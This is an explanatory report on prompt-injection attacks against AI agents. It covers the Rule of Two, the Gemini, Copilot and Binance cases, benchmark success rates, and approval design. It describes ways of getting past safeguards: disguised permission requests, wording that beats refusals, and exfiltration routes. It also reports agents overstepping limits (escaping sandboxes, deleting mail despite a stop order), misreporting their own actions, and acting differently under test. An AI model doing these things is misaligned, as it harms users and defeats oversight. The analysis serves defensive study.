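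Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical inbox assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email containing planted instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The attack fails if Email-Bot lacks any one of the properties listed in the rule.

| Property removed | What changes for Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
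|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The planted text never enters the model's input |
| Private data | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Email-Bot may follow the planted text, but it has nothing worth stealing |
| Unsupervised sending | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The message to the attacker never leaves |

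Meta mentions the drawbacks of these designs only in general terms, as friction for the user or limits on what the agent can do, but they can be serious for the owner of the mailbox.

An Email-Bot that processes only friends' mail ignores messages from the delivery company, the prospective landlord and the hospital's appointments office. Such messages most often need a routine reply, and the user would have to handle them personally. Planted text can also still arrive from a trusted address if an attacker takes over a friend's account, or if a friend forwards a message without noticing the text hidden in it.

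Taking away private data reduces the agent's usefulness the most, since an inbox assistant is of little use without access to the inbox. Users can come close to this design by setting up a separate forwarding address, as some did for Muse. The agent can then answer a friend's forwarded invitation, but it cannot look up what the friend wrote last month or check whether the user is free on Friday.

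If the user checks each draft before it is sent, Email-Bot can still read everything and write every reply, but replies to overnight mail wait until the user gets up and checks them. Someone with forty drafts to check will probably check the last less carefully than the first. Restricting Email-Bot to trusted recipients avoids the checking, but then it can't reply to anyone new.

An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the internet but not to private systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens those systems. An agent planning a holiday could compare hotels online before reading the user's calendar. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the hotels' websites is still in the model's input when the private data arrives. Someone other than the agent would therefore have to make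 the booking, or at least approve it.

### Where the rule gives out

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect users from an agent's own mistakes, invented facts or permissions wider than the task requires, and that it does not stop the less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

Less serious attacks can still be expensive for the user. OpenAI's 2025 article describes a user who asks an agent to research apartments, and a landlord who has planted text in a listing to make the agent recommend it. The agent needs no private data and no power to act, so it easily satisfies Meta's rule, but the user can still follow its recommendation, sign the lease and pay the rent.

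The rule is hardest to apply to an always-on personal assistant, because people want one that combines all three of the properties the rule says not to combine. The assistant has to read new messages as they arrive, which exposes it to untrusted text. It also has to know its user's affairs to tell which messages matter, and to book, reply and buy while the user is doing something else. Meta wrote in 2025 that some highly sought-after uses would be difficult to fit into the rule, such as a background process in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective". Ten months later it released Muse, which can have all three properties at once.

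A company can still satisfy the rule if the agent stops for approval before dangerous actions, as Google's agent is designed to do for purchases. But an option such as "always allow" removes that check for every action it covers. Matt Robb had chosen "always allow" before Muse gave away his address. Meta hopes that other AI programs will eventually supervise the agent in the user's place, and said in 2025 that it would continue to research this.

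Long-term memory creates a further problem. The rule applies to a single session, but planted text saved in memory comes back in later ones. A developer who counts properties session by session would miss that text unless they also counted the memory as untrusted.

### Gemini and the WhatsApp notifications

As of November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale. Security researchers found the flaws in Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that became public in 2026. They built working attacks to demonstrate the flaws and reported them to the companies.

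Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach disclosed the Gemini flaw on 3 June 2026 in research on the assistant's Android version. A feature called Utilities lets Gemini read and answer the phone's notifications. Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that an attacker only had to send a message that appeared as a notification, through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, text message or a similar service. The user did not need to install anything. When the user asked Gemini to read out the notifications, the attacker's text entered the model's input.

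From there, the text could change what Gemini said aloud, impersonate one of the user's contacts, trigger connected tools and plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. The connected tools could include smart-home controls and video streams. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) also lists data theft as a possible result.

Google had already added safeguards against this kind of attack after SafeBreach showed that malicious calendar invitations could manipulate Gemini. Yair got past them with a technique called Fake Context Alignment, which presented one conversation to Gemini's security checks and another to the user. In one version, the request for permission was in a foreign language, while the user heard a harmless, unrelated question from Gemini in English. If the user said yes, Gemini could treat the answer as permission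 for the hidden action.

This matters for the Agents Rule of Two, which relies on human approval whenever an agent needs all three properties. Yair's victim did respond, but to a different question. Approval protects users only if an attacker's text cannot influence how the agent asks for it.

Google fixed the flaw by improving the classifiers on its own servers, so users did not have to update anything. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Users who don't need the feature can turn off Utilities in Gemini's settings or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications, which removes this source. Yair concluded that developers should distrust everything that comes from outside, because "all external input is a potential instruction".

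### Repeated leaks from Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft fixed three sets of data leaks in its Copilot assistants during 2026. Researchers at the security company Varonis found the first, known as Reprompt. An attacker could put instructions for Copilot in the address of a link. Copilot would normally refuse to send data to an outside server, but the researchers found wording that got around the refusal. Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft in August 2025 and that Microsoft had patched the flaw by 13 January 2026.

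Varonis then found another attack, which it called CoSnitch. It also began with a single click on a specially made link. It could silently take data from apps the user had connected to Copilot, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, according to the United Nations University (UNU). The researchers had worked out the attack by repeatedly asking Copilot why it was blocking a certain action, until its answers revealed how to get around the block. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) dates Microsoft's patch to August.

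The third set, ReLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, and did not require a click. Cato AI Labs disclosed it on 3 December, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. Even if the victim never opened the email, an ordinary request could lead Copilot to retrieve it, and the instructions could then make Copilot leak confidential data from work emails, chats and files.

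AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the attacks could send data out: through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the area where that code runs, but the block failed. The Agents Rule of Two is reliable only if developers correctly identify every way an agent can send data out, and a developer relying on Microsoft's documentation would have missed this one.

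Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato's researchers were demonstrating the flaws and know of no real attacks, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a campaign that "looks to steal data from victims". The absence of known attacks is somewhat reassuring, but less so than for an ordinary break-in, because a victim whose logs show only authorised requests might have nothing to report.

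SafeBreach and Varonis each found a flaw in a company's assistant and later defeated that company's assistant again. Cato's team, which had exposed a similar flaw a year before ReLeak, concluded that "too little progress has been made". These companies sell security products or services, so they have an interest in alarming findings. Still, Google and Microsoft did patch the flaws, and the new attacks worked despite the protections already in place.

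### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was a real and very large attack. It involved a company's internal AI tool, not a consumer product, and the attackers reached the tool through an employee's computer. Binance's account of the theft does not mention prompt injection. The case is still relevant because, as in the other cases, the attackers used access that someone else had given to an AI system.

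Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the report that Binance published on 3 November. In September, a software engineer went through two rounds of job interviews with a fictitious company and downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. The engineer's security software did not detect the malicious code it contained. On 20 October, the attackers used this computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. On 29 October, they used one colleague's computer and credentials stolen from the other to begin emptying the wallets.

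The Binance hackers took about $6.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the first 233 million units of the currency XRP left in four minutes and that unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets and says it is repaying its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system.

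Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new part of the Binance hack. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model", he told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Since 2023, most security experts have asked what hackers can do with their own AI models, but Segal thinks too few have asked what hackers can do with the models their victims use. He calls the Binance hack the first large incident on the public record to raise that question.

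Segal sells a product that watches for suspicious activity in video calls, but the argument doesn't favour that product. Binance itself also listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. It's harder to judge how much the tool contributed. Binance has not explained how the tool helped the attackers reach the other two computers, and intruders who controlled one engineer's machine might have found another way.

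The Agents Rule of Two might well have allowed the tool. One of Meta's examples is an agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems without constant human approval, which Meta considers acceptable as long as the agent reads only trusted material. That restriction protects the agent from a malicious web page, but not from an intruder at an employee's keyboard, whose instructions it would treat as the employee's. Similarly, someone who stole an unlocked laptop could ask the personal agent on it to search the owner's mailbox.

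## How often attacks succeed and what small rates mean at scale

The email about a company restructuring succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the trials. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that only about one prompt injection in a thousand succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, one of its language models. These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wants. Both can be right because the rate depends heavily on who writes the attacks and how many attempts they are allowed.

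### How testers measure resistance

A tester first sets up a scenario with a task from the user, the tools the agent may use, and the part of the agent's input that the attacker controls. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives examples of that part, including a banner on a web page, the body of an email and the output of a tool. The tester also decides in advance what the attacker must achieve, such as making the agent send a private document to an outside address. A stricter test can require that the agent's last message give no hint of the attack, since many users read only that message.

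A fixed test gives every model the same list of attacks. This makes the comparison fair, but the test becomes less useful as developers train their models on similar attacks. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after each failure, based on how the agent responded.

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to make adaptive attacks. It earned a reward for each successful hijack, while the models defending against it earned one for resisting and still finishing the user's task. OpenAI then had GPT-Red and human testers separately attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The human testers found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red found one in 84%, so human testing alone would have made GPT-5.1 look far safer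 than it was.

A low attack success rate is of little use if the agent achieves it by refusing legitimate work. An agent that ignored all incoming email would resist every attack in it, but would also never answer the friend's dinner invitation. OpenAI therefore tested its models on harmless tasks that an over-cautious model might refuse. It reports that the training against GPT-Red did not affect ordinary abilities, but gives no refusal rate.

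Even a small share of wrong refusals adds up, because most messages are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose one message in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter stops 99% of hostile messages but also 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 messages, the filter would probably stop the one attack, along with about 100 messages that the user wanted the agent to handle.

### The newest published figures

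Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark made by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety testing, gives results from two tests. Gray Swan ran the first, using 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second test, OpenAI used attacks generated with GPT-Red, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them on average, up from 96.23%.

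OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker of this kind, so Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. But the gap between 8.5% and 0.21% exists partly because Gray Swan counts a scenario as a successful attack if any of 15 attempts works, while OpenAI averages over single queries.

The models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT on 7 October did less well than Astra (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* system card). Sol, the model for paying subscribers, resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Luna, the model for free users, resisted 95.80% (鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, in Chinese), so attacks succeeded against it about 20 times as often as against Astra.

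Luna, the free model, may have become easier to hijack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.77% for the previous Sol and 2.94% for the previous Luna. If OpenAI used the same test in October, Sol's rate fell to 2.87% while Luna's rose to 4.20%. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, whose system card appeared on 17 November.

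Less evidence is available for Google's current models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, has agents do long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, while attackers try to steal data or tamper with systems. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim promotes the company's own benchmark, but it also implies that attacks on Google's model had failed in the others.

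An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst of five in a test called LivePI. Attacks succeeded against it 29.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which did best, according to results collected in May by Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. The rates were far higher for attacks placed in a group chat, which succeeded against all five models in all 15 cases, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*.

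Meta released its Muse Wonder models for agents in October. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model card that assesses cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of human control. Pogorelec mentions no success rate for prompt injection, which is a different risk. Meta promised a fuller report with more safety tests and recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action.

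| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | One attempt | About 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | Any success in 100 adaptive attempts | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, GPT-Red attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
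| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, attacks in outside content | Average | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, attacks in outside content | Average | 4.20% | 鲍 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI | Average over scenarios of several kinds | 29.6% | Wizwand |

The table cannot be used to rank the companies. Gray Swan tested both Opus 4.7 and Astra, but with different attacks and numbers of attempts, so their attack success rates of 5–6% and 8.5% do not show which is harder to hijack.

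The success rate of attacks on the same model varies with its environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack when it worked in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A consumer agent that clicks through shopping sites is closer to the graphical interface case.

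### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds matters more than the chance for any one of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

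For Opus 4.7, p is about 0.001. With 100 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Gray Swan measured 5–6%, which is well below that.

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in one scenario out of ten, and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of success in the weak scenario and no chance in the rest, so the average is 6.3%. Differences in difficulty can only lower the average below the formula's result or leave it unchanged.

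The effect was larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts, then works out what the agent responds to and has a 1% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success is 42%, compared with 9.5% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. The attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark did adapt, so the low measured figure means that differences in difficulty outweighed whatever they learned.

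A success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, without one successful attack. Heaton also reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then made a targeted attack work roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

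The statistical uncertainty alone would have justified some caution. If the 720 runs had been independent random samples of all possible attacks, the true success rate could still have been as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the runs covered only 72 different scenarios, so up to 4% of all scenarios could have been vulnerable. Both limits also assume that attackers choose scenarios at random, whereas Rehberger looked for one that would work.

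How an attack reaches an agent can matter more than the number of attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked like routine work. Anthropic repeated the request 25 times, and Claude sent out secret credentials 24 times. Anthropic's defences rely on what the user appears to want, but here the user passed on the attacker's instructions. The 0.1% rate for Opus 4.7 does not cover this kind of attack.

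### Ten million agents

If 10 million agents each encounter one hostile message, and each message has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of hijacks is 10,000. The number of agents is realistic, since more than 10 million people had set up Muse by late October. The 0.1% rate comes from a different company's model, so this is an illustration, not a forecast for Meta.

If each agent encountered one such message a week, there would be about 520,000 hijacks a year, and an individual user would have a 5% chance of at least one. The total grows with the number of users even if each agent remains as hard to hijack as before, so this can happen without any company being careless.

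The average also doesn't show how the hijacks would be distributed. If the agents all run the same model, their failures are not independent. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack works on one agent in a thousand, or that one attack in a thousand works on nearly every agent and the others work on none. In the second case, a single message could hijack millions of agents, so an attacker would have good reason to search for it.

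An attacker can do that search in private, on a copy of the agent. OpenAI demonstrated this with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. A criminal could subscribe to a consumer agent, practise on their own account, and then send strangers only the message that worked.

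Some of the 10,000 hijacks would do little damage, for instance where the agent had no access to anything valuable. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's test rates are not the probability of a breach in actual use. That probability also depends on how many hostile messages agents encounter.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

Simon Willison has long argued that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, applied this to OpenAI's new browser, arguing that if there is any way past the safeguards, however obscure, a motivated attacker will find it. A machine part that fails by accident once in a thousand uses keeps failing at about that rate, but a filter that misses one attack in a thousand soon meets that attack much more often, because attackers reuse whatever gets through.

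Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources on it. Anthropic accepts that defences within the model will never be 100% effective. Both companies argue that the model is only one of several defences, so a successful injection need not cause a serious loss.

OpenAI's other defences include software that monitors for attacks, systems that quickly block new attacks, and a mode in which the browser agent works without the user's logins. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes an automated attacker that searches for working attacks so that the company can patch the weaknesses before criminals find them. According to Gizmodo, this attacker tests attacks in a simulator and refines them before making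 a final attempt.

Suppose, as an illustration, that limits on sending and paying make nine in ten of the 10,000 hijacks harmless, leaving 1,000 harmful ones. If OpenAI also blocks the campaign after the message has reached a tenth of its targets, 100 remain. This assumes that the defences fail independently, and they may not. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini used a single technique to get past both the security checks and the request for the user's permission.

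Willison welcomed OpenAI's rapid response to new kinds of attack. The company can watch its entire user base for them, so each one should work only briefly, although this doesn't help the people it reaches first. He also approved of the mode without logins. He was less impressed by layering defences, or "defense in depth", because it may give a false sense of security if an attack is harder but still possible. OpenAI's Watch Mode is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks at something else, but when Willison tried it on the programming site GitHub and on an online bank, the agent carried on both times.

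The two sides disagree partly because they have different victims in mind. Central monitoring works best against a campaign that sends one message to millions of people, because the repetition makes it easier to detect. An attacker who wants the mailbox of a particular journalist or executive may write a message for that person alone and revise it for weeks. The company then has much less to detect, and the success rate after 100 attempts is more relevant than the rate after one. Willison's standard is the safer one for people who might be singled out.

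Everyone else has to decide how much loss they can tolerate. Gizmodo quotes a warning that a language model may be the wrong tool for any job where even a small remaining risk is too much. The consulting firm Gartner judged the risk too high for companies and advised them to stop employees from using AI browsers at all. A household has less reason to refuse an agent for comparing hotel prices than for moving savings.

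### Attacks in real use

There is much less public evidence of attacks on ordinary users than of attacks in laboratories. Fortune (2025) reports that soon after the launch of Atlas, researchers manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. The browser company Brave, which had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks. The Atlas and Comet cases were demonstrations, as were the attacks on Gemini and Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2026.

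Montti (2026), in *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer*, warned in a June headline that hackers were already targeting AI agents. But these attempts may not have succeeded, and the agents targeted may not have been consumer products. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This suggests that some organisations have suffered such breaches, but we can't tell from an average how many, and a company's losses are a poor guide to a household's.

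The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety. As with the Copilot flaws, a hijacked agent can leave logs that look like ordinary work. Criminals have also had millions of consumer agents to target for only a few months, since Meta released Muse in September 2026 and Google made Tasks free in mid-November.

Attack success rates in laboratory tests could be higher or lower than those in real use. They could be higher because testers often let the attacker see how the agent responds, as OpenAI did with the simulated vending machine. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually sees nothing unless the attack works, which makes it harder to improve the next attempt. They could be lower because models may behave more carefully when they recognise a test. 鲍 reports that OpenAI warns its models increasingly do so, and that they sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.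 OpenAI was discussing tests of whether models respect restrictions, but its warning could also apply to tests of hijacking.

Researchers in a laboratory also count every attempt, including the failures, whereas the public learns of a real attack only if someone notices and reports it. The companies that run the agents can best fill this gap. They could use their monitoring to report how many planted messages they catch, how many hijacks they later confirm, and how long each new attack lasted before they blocked it.

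## Mistakes without an attacker and the limits of asking permission

Agents also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. In late September 2026, Muse accepted a stranger's offer for Matt Robb's keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb learned of the visit afterwards, from Muse.

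Muse also made a mistake with a different item, apparently suggesting to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta admitted this error to the Associated Press but did not explain it, according to Grantham-Philips. Robb and the keyboard buyer made amends, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He would consider using it again, but worried about what could have happened if a stranger had turned up at the home of "someone more vulnerable".

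### What Robb had allowed

Muse gave out the address because Robb had chosen "always allow" for Marketplace messages, so it could reply to buyers without asking each time. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over.

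David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". This is compatible with Robb's complaint, because Muse had permission to send the Marketplace messages it sent. But Robb had given that permission with one tap while thinking about answering a question about a keyboard. The same tap let Muse agree a price and tell a stranger where to come, which have very different consequences.

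Meta's description of Muse could have encouraged the misunderstanding. At launch, Meta said Muse checks with people before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". Someone who read that might well expect Muse to check before giving out a home address, but neither example covers replying on Marketplace or accepting an offer for one's own keyboard.

An earlier Marketplace feature showed sellers more clearly what they were approving. In March 2026, Meta added AI-written replies to buyers who ask whether an item is still available. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* explains that sellers turn these replies on while creating a listing, and can preview and edit them first. A seller who saw an address in the preview could delete it. The feature does much less than Muse, which can negotiate, but the seller knows what it will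 send and which question it will answer. Clear permissions matter on a site this large. People in the United States and Canada post more than 3.5 million Marketplace listings a day, according to Meta (2026).

Before Meta finished its review, Singleton said the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. If that is right, other users may also have given Muse more permission than they realised. A company that counts only breaches of its permission settings will miss these cases.

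### Misread, lost and exceeded instructions

Some mistakes begin with an ambiguous instruction. If a user asks an agent to "clear Friday afternoon", it might cancel the user's meetings or only stop others from booking new ones. The agent may choose the wrong meaning without showing doubt, then carry it out correctly.

In other cases the agent had the right instruction but lost it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described one on X in February 2026. The agent was OpenClaw, the hobbyists' program, as Meta had not yet released Muse. Yue asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting messages anyway. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

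Yue traced the failure to the size of her inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue had given her instruction to wait at the start of the task, so it was in the text that the software summarised, and she concluded that the summary had left it out. From then on, the model still had the instruction to clean up the inbox but not the instruction to ask first.

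This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits the way such software works. It also explains why the same routine had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, which never filled the model's input. Cautious users who first try an agent on a few unimportant messages could be misled in the same way.

An agent overreaches when it takes an unrequested step to help it finish a task. Anthropic has seen its Claude models "helpfully" break out of a restricted environment to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In its experience, weaker models tend to misunderstand the situation and make obvious mistakes. Stronger models go wrong less often, but they find more inventive ways to reach a goal, often by breaking an unwritten rule. Users of stronger agents may therefore see fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to predict.

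### Wrong facts, including facts about the agent itself

An agent can also follow its instructions and still be mistaken about the facts. One agent's message, "Yep, I'm here!", was false, and a buyer acted on it. These errors are hardest to detect when the agent is describing its own behaviour.

There is a dispute over whether Muse read Jason Aten's messages without permission. Muse gave Aten an explanation of how it had seen his notifications. Manton Reece, the programmer who makes the Mac app Micro.blog, tested whether this kind of access was possible. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his app to read the Mac's message database. The operating system blocked it, as it does any program without Full Disk Access. When Reece tried to reach the database through another program that had this access, the Mac displayed a permission request that Aten would have noticed.

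Reece concluded that Muse had clearly made up its explanation, and was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the message database without permission. The tests cannot establish what happened on Aten's computer, which Reece admits is very hard to reconstruct afterwards. But they do show that users should not treat an agent's account of its actions as a record of them. The model writes that account as it writes any other text, by producing a plausible continuation of its input.

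The wrong price in Robb's other sale could have come from any of these errors. Muse might have misunderstood the minimum, lost it during a long negotiation, decided that a lower offer would close the deal, or remembered the wrong number. The buyer would see the same message in each case, but a developer would need to know which error occurred. Keeping the minimum permanently in the model's input would help if Muse had lost it, but not if Muse had decided to go below it.

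### One-time permission and standing permission

Companies protect against such mistakes mainly through approval requests, which are messages asking the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. After the model requests an action, the software pauses the loop, shows the user what the agent is about to do, and continues only if the user agrees. A one-time permission covers a single action, such as sending one email, while a standing permission covers every action of a certain kind until the user withdraws it.

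A button marked "always allow" turns an approval request into a standing permission. Users often first see it when they connect a new service, which is when they know least about how the agent will behave. Robb's choice was reasonable if he expected a series of questions about whether the keyboard was still for sale.

Standing permissions also become outdated. A user may save an address for one sale and forget about it before the next. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's servers can change after the user has approved it, so the original decision to trust it may no longer apply. A permission that expires after a week, or when a listing closes, would limit both problems, but the agent would have to ask again.

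An approval request prevents a mistake only if the user can recognise the mistake from the request. If Muse had shown Robb a draft offering an item for $100 below the minimum, Robb would probably have noticed. But if an agent proposes a hotel relying on incorrect information that parking is free, the request may show the correct name, dates and price, and the user will approve it. Approval requests let users catch misread instructions and overreach more easily than wrong facts, because users know what they wanted but may not know whether the agent's information is correct.

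The software must also wait for the answer before it does anything risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the program loaded a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project's folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code load such settings after the user has answered.

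### When Muse, dots and Gemini ask

Meta, OpenAI and Google use different triggers for approval requests.

| Agent | When it asks | What the user can set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase | Which apps it connects to and how much access it gets in each, including standing permissions | Meta |
| Dots | Depends on what the user has said a dot may do alone | Custom Rules for a dot's actions | OpenAI |
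| Tasks in Gemini | When an instruction is ambiguous, and before it presses a "buy" button | Which connectors are on, and whether it may use saved passwords | Europa Press |

Meta uses the type of action to determine when the agent must ask permission. This rule is easy to explain and enforce, because the surrounding software can recognise a request to send an email regardless of why the model made it. But actions of the same type can have very different effects. For example, a message that says "yes" and one that gives a home address both count as Marketplace replies.

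Google's agent also asks the user when it is uncertain, as it did in the dinner example when it asked whether the party would prefer 7:15 or 9:00. This reduces misread instructions only when the model detects the ambiguity, because a model that confidently picks the wrong meaning will not ask. The request before a purchase is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain.

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents whose users set their goals and define what they can do on their own. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. This approach suits people with different needs, since a landlord might let a dot answer every enquiry about a flat while a person living alone would not. But users have to anticipate the dangerous cases, and Robb, a professional technology reviewer,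 did not anticipate the one he faced.

### Custom rules and activity logs

A custom rule is an instruction that applies to all of an agent's future work, such as "never agree to a pickup without asking me". Robb gave Muse almost exactly that instruction after the buyer's visit. How well a rule protects the user depends on where the software keeps it. If the rule is only in the model's input, the model can misread it, and compaction can remove it, as Yue believes happened to hers. If ordinary software checks each requested action against the rule, that software enforces the rule even when the model has misread it or no longer has it in its input.

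The documentation for Grok Bot relies partly on the weaker kind. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises people to tell the bot in each request what it may do and where it must stop. It recommends explicit limits for sending messages or invitations, publishing, payments, deleting or overwriting data, changing permissions, altering live systems, and accepting legal terms. In one example, a user asks the bot to draft a change to an advertising budget without touching the campaign, show the current figure, the proposed figure and the expected effect, and then ask for approval.

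That is a good model for an approval request, because someone who sees both figures can judge the change in seconds. But the user must first write a careful paragraph before delegating a task, and few people will do that for every errand. Grok Bot's approval controls are meant to work alongside these written limits.

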